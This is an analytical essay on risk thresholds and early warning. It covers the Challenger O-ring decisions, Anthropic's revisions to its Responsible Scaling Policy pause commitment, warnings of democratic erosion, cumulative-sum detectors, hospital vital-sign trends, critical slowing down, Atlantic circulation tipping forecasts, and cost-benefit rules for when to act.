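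The 24 safe flights before the accident also reassured people more than they should have. Feynman reported that some managers put the risk of disaster at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers' estimates were closer to 1 in 100. Even at 1 in 100, there was a 79 percent chance that all 24 flights would be safe, so the safe flights were only weak evidence for the managers' lower estimate.

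On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, recommended waiting until it was at least 12 °C, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Soot had also got past a ring on one warm-weather flight, and the engineers' charts left out most of the flights without damage. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The commission later examined all the flights together and found damage after every launch below 16 °C, but after only 4 of the 21 launches at or above that temperature.

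The commission's 1986 report treated this mainly as a failure of management and communication. The officials who gave final approval did not know about Thiokol's first recommendation or the rings' recent history. NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks, in the report's words, apparently because they "got away with it last time".

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records for years and reached a different conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules, and that the engineers themselves had repeatedly judged the damage acceptable and recommended flying. She called this "normalization of deviance". People come to treat something they hadn't expected as normal, because each small extension of what they accept seems justified by the last. When the engineers finally objected, they were arguing against their own earlier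 assessments, in an organisation that expected numerical evidence.

The two accounts suggest different remedies. If the problem was that bad news didn't reach the top, better reporting would fix it. If Vaughan is right, better-informed officials might well have accepted the risk, because the reports would have described it as acceptable. Vaughan's explanation seems stronger for 1981 to 1985, when the limit moved without anyone needing to hide anything. It is less convincing about the last evening, when managers overruled engineers who were plainly worried. Later events also favour Vaughan. NASA reorganised its safety oversight after Challenger, but then came to treat foam breaking off the fuel tank as routine. In 2003 damage from a piece of this foam destroyed the shuttle Columbia.

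### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Nobody at NASA announced that the limit on O-ring damage had changed. The AI company Anthropic rewrote its limits openly and published its reasons.

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. It committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to comply with the safety procedures for them. Anthropic's statement for the British government, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, called this perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* still promised that if a model in training became as capable as one that needed stricter security, "we will pause training until we have implemented" that security.

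Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter requirements are now mostly in the second group, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company still promises to delay development or deployment if necessary in two situations, both of which concern models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress:

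- It has such a model or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic would then delay until it matched their safety.

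Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is when a company would lose the most by pausing. In April, after readers asked about the wording, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. One was that it was much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that stronger models were released before the studies finished. Another was that governments had been slow to act. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to require safeguards too, but a company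 that isn't sure whether a model has crossed one can't argue for this very convincingly. Groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment were in much the same position when they didn't know where disaster began.

The remaining reason was that some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, a research organisation, had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

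Critics saw Anthropic's easing of its safety restrictions as a broken promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member wrote of no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Sailors tied Ulysses to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens when he heard them, which would not have worked if he could untie the rope. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now consider all AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Many expect Anthropic to make some effort, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

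The critics' best evidence is a footnote in the 2023 policy. In it, Anthropic wrote that it would not count risks from other companies' models when judging its own, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It added that a catastrophic risk from its own models would not be acceptable "just because other language models pose a catastrophic risk". Anthropic had therefore considered the argument from competition in advance and rejected it.

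### Telling a justified revision from an evasion

Some lines should be moved. The dam's failure point may fall as its core ages, or an engineer may learn that the core is stronger than the plans suggested. But an owner who raises the line from 100 to 120 litres a minute when the reading is 105 will also say that new information justifies the change.

One way to check the change is to ask whether the owner would have made it with the reading at 50. A discovery about the clay is equally valid at any reading. If somebody thought of the argument for 120 only when the reservoir had to be lowered, the cost of lowering it probably prompted the change. It therefore helps to schedule reviews before anyone knows what the readings will be.

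As with the self-torturer's plan, a reason that was foreseeable from the start is a poor excuse for a later change. Competition is therefore a poor excuse for Anthropic's change, since the footnote shows it was foreseeable. Measurement problems are a better one, because although the 2023 policy acknowledged that the tests were difficult, the company says the thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had anticipated.

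The timing is harder to judge. In its favour, Anthropic says that it had not yet faced a situation in which pausing alone would make the world less safe, and that it wanted to change the policy before reaching the higher levels. But on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new version, Anthropic had reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The old policy did not yet require a pause, but it was getting close to requiring one.

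The record of past changes can help too. Suppose an honest organisation loosens its rule half the time and tightens it the other half, while an evasive one always loosens it. If you start with a 20 percent suspicion of evasion, four loosenings in a row should raise it to 80 percent. However, if people tend to draw lines cautiously at first, an honest organisation might loosen them 80 percent of the time, and the same four changes would raise the suspicion only to 38 percent. Anthropic's record is mixed:

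| Version | Loosened or dropped | Tightened or added |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full testing at least every six months, formerly every three; early signs of self-replication lead to more tests instead of stricter safeguards | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| March 2025 | The promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below it | A threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
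| May 2025 | Protection against theft by sophisticated insiders | |
| February 2026 | The unilateral commitment to pause | Regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases |
| April 2026 | | Power for its oversight trust to request outside reviews |

A count of the changes would not show that most of the additions are duties to test, report and explain, while the largest item in the middle column is a duty to stop.

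A revised rule should also still be able to require something unwelcome. NASA's constraint on launches after April 1985 failed this test because managers could waive it each time, so no amount of damage would automatically have stopped a flight. Anthropic's new conditions could still require a delay, but Anthropic itself decides whether it has a significant lead and whether its rivals' safety case is strong.

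Anthropic seems to have changed its strategy and argued for the change openly. Its argument that pausing alone might not reduce the overall danger is serious, but it was almost as serious in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise anyway and got credit for it. Other companies and governments now have good reason to discount any commitment that a company can cancel by itself. If anything can replace such a commitment, it is probably a rule enforced from outside, which Anthropic also says it wants.

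### What it costs to sound the alarm

People who raise an alarm early can lose the trust they will need later, even if they are right about the danger. In *Alarm or Caution?*, the political scientists Somer and McCoy (2026) studied this problem in countries where elected governments erode democracy step by step. They count 25 such countries since 1990. Only four have returned to their original level of democracy, and only Sri Lanka has stayed there for more than five years.

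Each step in this process can look like ordinary politics. A government that won an election is entitled to change policies its opponents like, and the changes often go through parliament. Opponents therefore disagree about whether they are seeing bad policy or a threat to democracy. Somer and McCoy call this "regime uncertainty". They divide the defenders of democracy into three groups. *Alarmists* see an imminent threat and want extraordinary measures now, such as impeachment or a general strike. *Cautioners* see some violations but want to stick to normal opposition until there is more evidence. *Strategic alarmists* share the alarmists' fears but use normal methods as far as they can, because they doubt the public is convinced.

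All three groups appeared in Türkiye in 2010, when the government put 26 constitutional amendments to a single vote. Most strengthened civil liberties or social rights, but a few made it easier to fill the courts with loyalists. Cautioners judged the amendments one by one, decided the good outweighed the bad and voted yes under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes". Alarmists looked at the whole pattern of the government's behaviour and saw a change that might be irreversible. Some strategic alarmists saw the same danger but still voted yes, hoping to avoid provoking the government and alienating its supporters.

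An opposition party that warns of the end of democracy is also competing for power, so voters may suspect that it is exaggerating. Warnings can also discourage the party's own supporters. In Venezuela, opponents of Hugo Chávez backed a coup and a general strike in 2002 and 2003 but failed to remove him. In 2004 they denounced the result of a recall referendum as fraudulent, then struggled to get their supporters to vote in local elections. The next year they boycotted the legislative elections, which helped Chávez's party take complete control of the legislature and the Supreme Court.

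Turkish opposition politicians have mostly done the opposite, telling voters that elections are winnable while privately admitting how unfair the contest has become. Somer and McCoy think this may have slowed the erosion of democracy but has not stopped it. Türkiye's decline was more moderate than Venezuela's, so the comparison cannot show which approach works better.

Agreement usually becomes easier as evidence of danger grows. In March 2025 the Democratic leader in the US Senate helped Republicans avoid a government shutdown, which angered many Democrats who wanted to resist the Trump administration. In late January 2026, after immigration officers had killed two American citizens in Minneapolis, the party quickly united in threatening a partial shutdown.

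Somer and McCoy suggest that agreeing on an assessment of the threat may matter more for defenders of democracy than getting the assessment right. That fits the experiments with chips, where groups did well when everyone knew the same threshold. But a shared assessment can also lead a whole opposition into a failed strike, and agreement takes time to reach. Venezuela's opposition parties united in 2015, about 15 years after Chávez came to power, and won a supermajority in the legislature. By then the government controlled the Supreme Court, which blocked much of what the new legislature tried to do.

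## Detecting a slow change instead of waiting for a level

In Türkiye, cautioners judged the 2010 constitutional amendments one at a time, while alarmists looked at the whole pattern. The dam's owner can likewise judge each weekly seepage reading alone or look at the readings together. If normal seepage is 50 litres a minute, readings of 56, 58, 57 and 60 are all far below the alarm at 100, but together they are good evidence of a rise. A running total of the excess over normal can detect that rise, just as a running total can reveal a series of small trespasses.

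### The time between false alarms

Allowing more false alarms can make a detector faster. Statisticians measure this trade-off with the *average run length*, the mean number of readings before an alarm. A good detector has a long run length while nothing has changed, when every alarm is false, and a short one after a real change.

Suppose the weir readings vary randomly around 50 litres a minute with a standard deviation of 5. An alarm set at three standard deviations either side of normal will go off by chance about once in 370 readings, according to *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from the statistics software company SigmaXL. With weekly readings, that is about once every seven years. If the alarm is set only for high readings, false alarms are half as frequent, at one every 741 weeks, or 14 years.

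However, if seepage rises by 5 litres and stays there, a limit of 65 takes 44 weeks on average to trigger an alarm. Lowering the limit to 60 cuts the delay to about 6 weeks, but then a false alarm comes every 44 weeks on average.

### Page's cumulative sum

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a method that improves on both limits, the *cumulative sum* or CUSUM:

1. Start with a total of zero.
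2. After each reading, subtract the normal level and an allowance *k*, and add the result to the total.
3. If the total is now below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the total passes a limit *h*.

As a formula, with *x*ₜ for the reading and μ₀ for the normal level, the total is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − μ₀ − *k*)

The allowance makes ordinary readings lower the total. The floor at zero stops a long quiet period from building up a large negative total, which a later rise would have to cancel before anyone noticed it.

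Here is an example without noise, in standard deviations. Readings rise by 0.2 each period, *k* is 0.5 and *h* is 5.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading above normal | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 6.4 |

The cumulative sum passes 5 in period 10, while the reading reaches a fixed limit of 3 only in period 15. At the dam, the same drift is a rise of 1 litre a week. The cumulative-sum alarm goes off in week 10, when seepage is 60. The owner's alarm, set at 100, goes off 40 weeks later, in week 50. That delay is five times as long as the operators need to lower the reservoir.

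An alarm at 60 litres is evidence that something has changed, but it doesn't mean the dam is in danger. The sensible response is therefore to send an engineer to look, and to keep a level trigger for lowering the reservoir.

The cumulative sum is not faster because it gives more false alarms. With these settings, it gives one every 465 readings, according to the textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, compared with 370 for the fixed limit. Both figures count alarms in either direction. Another software company, JMP, gives the average delay after a jump of one standard deviation as 10.38 readings. Counting only upward alarms roughly doubles the time between false ones:

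| Rule at the dam | Weeks between false alarms | Weeks to notice a lasting rise of 5 litres |
|---|---|---|
| Any reading above 65 | 741 | 44 |
| Any reading above 60 | 44 | 6 |
| Cumulative sum, *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 | About 930 | 10 |

Noise reduces the cumulative sum's lead in the steady-rise example. A chance high reading can set off either alarm early, but noise speeds up the fixed limit more. If each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, then by a rough calculation the fixed limit goes off after 11 periods on average and the cumulative sum after about 9, so the lead shrinks from five periods to about two.

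A fixed limit catches large, sudden jumps sooner than the cumulative sum. After a jump of five standard deviations, the limit nearly always goes off at the next reading, while the cumulative sum usually takes two readings. An owner can run both but will get more false alarms.

The user can also start the total at *h*/2 instead of zero. SigmaXL calculates that this cuts the average delay from 10.38 readings to 6.35, but also shortens the time between false alarms from 465 readings to 430. That seems worthwhile after a repair, when there is reason to suspect that something is still wrong.

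### When the change is gradual

The settings depend on what the user wants to detect. Lecture slides from the University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026) recommend making *k* half the size of the jump the user is looking for. A 1986 proof by Moustakides, described in *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021), supports this choice. It shows that for a jump of 2*k*, no other rule with the same time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay than the cumulative sum.

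A slow rise has no single size, so the proof does not cover it. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022), a paper on monitoring hospitals' failure rates, lists a sudden change among the core assumptions of the methods it compares. In its simulations, charts tuned to a rise of 40 or 80 percent sometimes took extremely long to detect one. This was much less of a problem for a chart that estimated the size of the rise from the data. Estimating the size might also help with a gradual change, but the paper tested only sudden ones.

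Judging by the noise-free arithmetic, a lower allowance works better for slower rises. If readings rise by only 0.02 standard deviations each period, the total passes 5 in period 47, while the reading itself doesn't reach 3 until period 150. Halving *k* to 0.25 lets the total start growing sooner, though *h* then has to be about 8.5 to keep false alarms equally rare. With these settings, the alarm comes in period 42 instead of 47. For the faster rise of 0.2, it comes in period 10 with either setting.

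Noise makes the fixed-limit alarm go off sooner here too, but the alarm still has only an even chance of having gone off by period 60. The slower the rise, the more weeks of warning an owner gains by adding up the readings.

All these run lengths assume that the random errors are independent. At a weir they often aren't, because a wet month raises four readings in a row, and the cumulative sum treats them as four separate pieces of evidence. The owner would get more false alarms than the tables indicate unless someone first adjusted the readings for rain.

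### When the detector adjusts to the danger

The formula also needs a figure for normal. If software keeps recalculating that figure from recent data, it could miss a slow rise, as the technician did when comparing seepage with a five-year average. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), which applies the cumulative sum to data going into machine-learning systems, instead takes as normal the mean of the data the system is supposed to handle.

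Suppose the dam's software uses the average of the previous *w* readings as normal, and seepage rises by *r* each week. That average equals the reading from (*w* + 1)/2 weeks ago, so the latest reading is always above "normal" by

*r*(*w* + 1)/2

With 12 readings in the average and seepage rising by 4 litres a year, the gap between a new reading and the average is half a litre. That is far less than the allowance of 2.5, so any alarm would be due to chance. If normal were fixed at 50, the cumulative sum would trigger the alarm in week 58, when seepage was still below 55.

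The Sahm rule also has this weakness because its baseline moves. If unemployment rose by 0.04 percentage points a month for five years, it would end up 2.4 points higher, but the reading would never exceed 0.48, just below the threshold of 0.5.

The remedy is to calculate the normal value from a set reference period and keep that value fixed. The owner should choose a long period, because any error in the baseline becomes permanent. An average of 16 readings has a standard error of 1.25 litres. If the average is 1.25 litres too low, a false alarm comes about every 140 weeks instead of every 930.

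A fixed baseline also causes repeated false alarms when the normal reading has changed. If the owner installs a new weir that reads 5 litres higher, the cumulative-sum alarm will go off after about ten weeks, and again about ten weeks after each restart. Somebody then has to set a new baseline, which is also an easy way to hide an inconvenient rise. Running both weirs side by side for a few months shows how much of the difference comes from the instrument.

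### Trends in hospital patients

Hospital staff measure patients' pulse, breathing, blood pressure, temperature and blood oxygen every few hours, but most warning scores use only the latest values. In a large study, *The value of vital sign trends for detecting clinical deterioration*, Churpek, Adhikari and Edelson (2016) tested whether adding trends improved predictions of cardiac arrest, transfer to intensive care or death.

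They had records of 269,999 admissions to five hospitals, 16,452 of which ended in one of these outcomes. They built their models on 60 percent of the data and tested them on the rest. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random case that ended badly than to a random case that didn't. Guessing at random would score 0.50. A model with only current values scored 0.74, and adding trends raised that to 0.78.

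The effect on accuracy depended on the type of trend. Adding the slope of a vital sign raised accuracy by 0.013 on average, and adding its lowest earlier value raised it by 0.012, but adding the change since the last reading lowered it by 0.002. Noise probably explains much of this. The difference between two readings contains the errors of both, while a line fitted through six readings averages out much of the error. If the errors are independent, estimating the rate of change from the last two readings is about six times as noisy as estimating it from the slope through six. A nurse who only compares each reading with the last one is therefore using a poor trigger for detecting change.

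An improvement of 0.04 is real but modest, and most of the predictive accuracy came from levels. The evidence is also thin. *The value of vital sign trends in predicting and monitoring clinical deterioration* (Brekke, Puntervoll and colleagues, 2019) found only two studies that met its criteria among 7,366 references. It rated the certainty of Churpek's evidence as low, partly because the data came from old records. The other study, of 44,531 Canadian admissions, found that breathing scores worsened in patients who died and improved in those who survived, but the differences were not statistically significant. Neither study tested whether patients do better when an alarm uses trends.

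### Slower recovery before a collapse

Some systems change very little on average until they suddenly collapse. A clear lake can absorb more and more fertiliser for years and then turn green within a season. A cumulative sum of the lake's clarity might show almost no change beforehand. In a 2009 review, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues described a warning that could still work, based on how quickly the system recovers from small disturbances.

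A marble in a steep bowl soon returns to the bottom after a push. If the bowl gradually becomes shallower, the marble takes longer to return, even though its resting place hasn't moved. Scientists call this *critical slowing down*. It raises the *autocorrelation* in a series of measurements, meaning that each value resembles the previous one more closely. It also raises the variance, because disturbances pile up before the system recovers from them.

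In the simplest model, a fraction ρ of each disturbance remains after one period. The autocorrelation between neighbouring readings is then ρ, and the variance is

σ² / (1 − ρ²)

where σ² is the variance of the random shocks. If half of each disturbance remains, the variance is 1.3 times σ². If 90 percent remains, it is 5.3 times σ². The appeal of this method is that nobody needs to know where the system will collapse.

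There is some evidence that this method works. In *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down*, Lenton, Livina and colleagues (2012) reanalysed three records of past climate and three simulated collapses of an ocean current. They found robust signs of slowing before one abrupt warming near the end of the last ice age. But a method that works on a known collapse may also give false alarms.

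The ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings measured how often this happens in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012). They fitted two models to each of three data sets, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching collapse. They simulated each model 500 times and checked how well a rising variance distinguished the two. They also tried a statistical method that compares how well each model explains the data.

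| Data | Crashes caught with 5% false alarms: variance | Crashes caught with 5% false alarms: model comparison | False alarms when catching 90% of crashes: variance | False alarms when catching 90% of crashes: model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population, 40 observations | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory, 16 observations | 5% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice-age climate record, 121 observations | 5% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

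In the two sets based on real data, variance detected about 5 percent of crashes at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, which is no better than chance. Comparing models did much better in most cases, but the simulated data came from the same models that the method compares. This gave the method an advantage, because a real lake might follow neither model.

### Looking only at systems that collapsed

Much of the evidence for these warnings comes from collapses that had already happened. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) showed that choosing cases this way can mislead. They simulated animal populations in constant conditions, so no tipping point was approaching. In 266 simulations, the population died out by chance. Many of these populations showed rising variance and autocorrelation beforehand, and the rise was stronger than in simulations not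 selected for collapse.

A stable population dies out by chance only after an unusual run of losses. During such a run, each value is close to the previous one and far from the average, which looks like slow recovery. A follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), found the same pattern in any large chance swing away from the average, even when the population recovered.

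The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the chance of the evidence if someone is innocent with the chance that they are innocent given the evidence. Suppose 10 of 1,000 lakes are approaching collapse, and a warning sign appears in 25 percent of these and 5 percent of the others. That gives two or three correct warnings and about 50 false ones, so only about 1 warning in 20 is right, although someone who studied only collapsed lakes would find that a quarter of them had shown the sign.

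A fair test has to include systems that survived. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, had such a comparison for ten beehives in northern Italy. Five had a heavy mite infestation and collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature in each hive every 20 minutes. On the same scale as the hospital study, where 0.50 is chance, these were the results:

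| Trend in the hive | Accuracy with daily averages | Accuracy with 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Falling mean temperature did better than either of the sophisticated indicators, though none did well and ten hives are too few to be sure of the ranking. In some hives, the temperature stayed stable while the colony shrank. In the researchers' simulations, the warning signs took about 1,600 days of data to become statistically significant, but the infestation can kill a colony within a year or two.

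### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

These statistics are most contested when applied to the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. Its collapse would severely affect the climate around the North Atlantic. Instruments have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, so researchers use the sea surface temperature south of Greenland, which has a longer record, as an indicator.

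In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) analysed this record from 1870 to 2020. They subtracted twice the global average warming, because this region is expected to warm faster than the world as a whole, and used the years before 1924 as a fixed baseline. Variance and autocorrelation had both been above their normal range since about 1970. Assuming the circulation was moving steadily towards a tipping point, they calculated when it would reach that point. One method gave 2057 and another 2065, with a 95 percent interval of 2037 to 2109.

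They calculated variance in 50-year windows, so the figure available in 2020 describes the period centred on 1995. A shorter window would give a more current but noisier figure, so the trade-off is again between speed and false alarms.

The date also depends on the correction for global warming. When Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen subtracted the global average once instead of twice, the estimate moved from 2065 to 2123, with an interval of 2075 to 2288. They chose the factor of two by comparing their indicator with more direct estimates of the circulation, so it wasn't arbitrary, but it is difficult to plan around a date that can move by 58 years.

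Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, raised a more basic problem. The method that had given 2065 assumes a tipping point, so it can't provide evidence that there is one. When they applied it to simulated data from a system that cannot tip, it still gave a date every time. TerraDaily reported that their estimates ranged from 2050 to 8065 when they used other temperature records and indicators for the Atlantic.

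The old records are also sparse, because ships measured the sea surface in few places in the nineteenth century. Researchers have since filled the gaps with estimates, which can make early temperatures look smoother than they were. Variance might therefore rise as coverage improves, even if the ocean has not changed. A fixed baseline does not protect against this kind of drift, because people measured differently during the baseline period.

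Other researchers still defend a date in this century. In *Machine-learning prediction of tipping with applications to the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, Panahi, Kong and colleagues (2024) put a potential collapse between 2040 and 2065. This matches the earlier estimate, but adds little confidence if both depend on the same short history.

Another approach is to look for a physical sign that the Atlantic circulation is approaching collapse. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) simulated a collapse in a detailed climate model and found that, beforehand, the amount of fresh water the circulation carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary reaches a minimum. Estimates suggest that the real ocean is heading the same way. *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen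 and Dijkstra, 2026) used a finer ocean simulation and found that the Gulf Stream moved 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the collapse. These signs are more convincing than a rise in variance alone because they have a known mechanism, but they still depend on the model being right about how a collapse would happen.

The Atlantic overturning circulation may not collapse at all. Baker, Bell and colleagues subjected 34 climate models to extreme greenhouse warming and fresh water in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* (2025). The circulation weakened but never stopped completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water up. Guo, Yang and colleagues reported a model in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt* (October 2026) in which the circulation became weak enough to count as collapsed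 by a common threshold, yet promptly recovered when the climate cooled. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) disputes that the circulation has even weakened so far.

Climate models may make the circulation look more stable than it is, so their results don't rule out a collapse. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change considers a collapse very unlikely this century but has lowered its confidence in this from high to medium. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* notes that simulations at every level of complexity have now produced abrupt weakening when researchers added enough fresh water. The statistics give some reason to worry, but the dates are too unreliable to serve as a deadline for action.

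Longer direct measurements would help, though perhaps not soon. In *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014) studied a climate model simulation in which the circulation collapsed, and found up to 250 years of warning after about 550 years of monitoring. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) compared 50,000 simulated collapses with simulations without a collapse, and found that the standard indicators could not distinguish the two groups 200 years ahead.

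## Where to put the line and when to redraw it

A cumulative-sum alarm can show that seepage at the dam has probably risen, but it can't show whether the rise justifies lowering the reservoir. Suppose that lowering it for a season costs $2 million in lost water and electricity, and that a collapse would cost $500 million. The right decision then depends on how likely a collapse is.

### When acting is worth the cost

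Let *p* be the probability that the dam fails this season if nobody acts, *L* the loss that acting would prevent, and *C* the cost of acting. Doing nothing costs *pL* on average. Lowering the reservoir costs *C*, whether or not the dam was about to fail. The owner should therefore act when

*pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*

Here *C*/*L* is 2/500, so the line is a probability of 0.4 percent. An owner who lowers the reservoir at exactly that probability is right to do so, even though the dam will be sound 249 times out of 250.

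The probability and the cost in this rule have to cover the same period. A weekly chance of 1 in 5,000 is only 0.02 percent, which looks far below the line, but over a 26-week season it comes to about 0.5 percent, which is above it. The loss should also include the damage to everyone. If the owner would pay for only $100 million of the damage and the town downstream would bear the rest, a line based only on the owner's share would be 2 percent, five times too high. This is a good reason to let a regulator set the line.

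### From a probability to a reading

The technician reads litres, not probabilities. To convert one into the other, an engineer needs a *base rate*, meaning how common weak dams are before anyone looks at the weir, and a *likelihood ratio*, meaning how much more common a given reading is at weak dams than at sound ones. They combine like this:

odds after the reading = odds before the reading × likelihood ratio

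Suppose 1 dam in 1,000 is weak enough to fail this season unless somebody lowers the reservoir. The table gives invented figures for the season's highest reading at 100,000 dams.

| Highest reading (litres a minute) | Weak dams | Sound dams | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the dam is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | 10 | 79,920 | 0.125 | 0.01% |
| 60–79 | 20 | 15,984 | 1.25 | 0.13% |
| 80–99 | 30 | 2,997 | 10 | 1.0% |
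| 100 or more | 40 | 999 | 40 | 3.8% |

The odds that a dam is weak start at 1 to 999 and have to reach 1 to 249 before acting is worthwhile. The owner therefore needs a reading with a likelihood ratio of at least 4, which puts the line at 80.

When a danger is rare and the harm is large, even a well-placed line can produce many false alarms. With the line at 80, the alarm goes off at 70 weak dams and 3,996 sound ones, or 57 false alarms for every real one. The owners together spend $8.1 billion on lowering reservoirs and prevent $35 billion in losses. With the line at 100, there would be 25 false alarms for every real one, but 30 more dams would collapse, leaving the owners about $9 billion worse off.

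If weak dams were ten times rarer, though, even a dam with a reading above 100 would have a slightly less than 0.4 percent chance of being weak. No reading in the table would then justify lowering the reservoir, and the owner would need a better indicator or a cheaper response.

The calculation assumes that enough time remains to act at 80, so the owner also has to work out the highest safe line from the growth rate and the lead time, and use the lower of the two. It also assumes that operators respond to the fifty-eighth alarm as promptly as to the first, which they probably won't. If they start to ignore half of the alarms, the line prevents half as much loss. Each false alarm therefore costs somewhat more than $2 million, by an amount that is hard to estimate.

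### Whether to wait for another reading

The owner can gather more evidence instead of acting at once. This is worth doing only if the result could change the decision and enough time would remain to act on it.

Suppose the chance that the dam is weak is 1 percent, which is high enough under the rule to justify lowering the reservoir at a cost of $2 million. An engineer could instead drill into the embankment for $50,000 and report in a week. The test detects 90 percent of weak dams but wrongly flags 10 percent of sound ones. If the dam is certain to survive the week, testing first costs about $770,000 on average, including losses from the occasional collapse of a weak dam that passed the test, compared with $2 million for lowering the reservoir immediately.

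Now suppose the chance of weakness is 5 percent. If the dam passes the test, the chance falls to about 0.6 percent, which is still above the line. The owner would lower the reservoir whatever the engineer found, so the drilling would waste $50,000 and a week.

A useful test can also become worthless if it takes too long. In the 1 percent case, testing stops being the better choice if a weak dam has more than about a 27 percent chance of collapsing during the week of drilling. People who ask for one more study should therefore be able to say which result would change their minds and what could happen while they wait for it.

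### Which mistake can be undone

Waiting is worth more when the action is irreversible. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck give the example of a factory that costs $1,600 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will go to either $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now yields an expected profit of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises yields an expected $773 in today's money, because the firm avoids being stuck with a factory it can't unbuild if the price falls.

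Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher had applied similar reasoning to nature in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). People who leave a wild area alone can still develop it later, but they can't undo development. If they may learn more about what the area is worth, they should be less willing to develop it now than the average costs and benefits suggest.

Arrow and Fisher's reasoning favours whichever choice keeps more options open. For a company deciding whether to build a factory, that means waiting. At the dam, it means lowering the reservoir early, because rain will refill it but nothing will undo a collapse. People sometimes cite this work as a general argument for waiting, but it favoured waiting in Arrow and Fisher's case because the irreversible act was also the harm.

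The decision is hard when both the action and the harm are irreversible, as when a city will flood without a barrier that costs billions. The argument doesn't settle these cases, and the best option is often a cheaper step that gives more time to decide.

### Cheap steps first

An owner who can only lower the reservoir completely or do nothing has one line, at 0.4 percent. Suppose the same response can happen in stages:

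| Step | Extra cost | Extra share of the loss it prevents | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily readings, with a crew on standby | $10,000 | 10% | 0.02% |
| Lower the reservoir partway | $400,000 | 50% | 0.16% |
| Lower it completely | $1.59 million | 40% | 0.8% |

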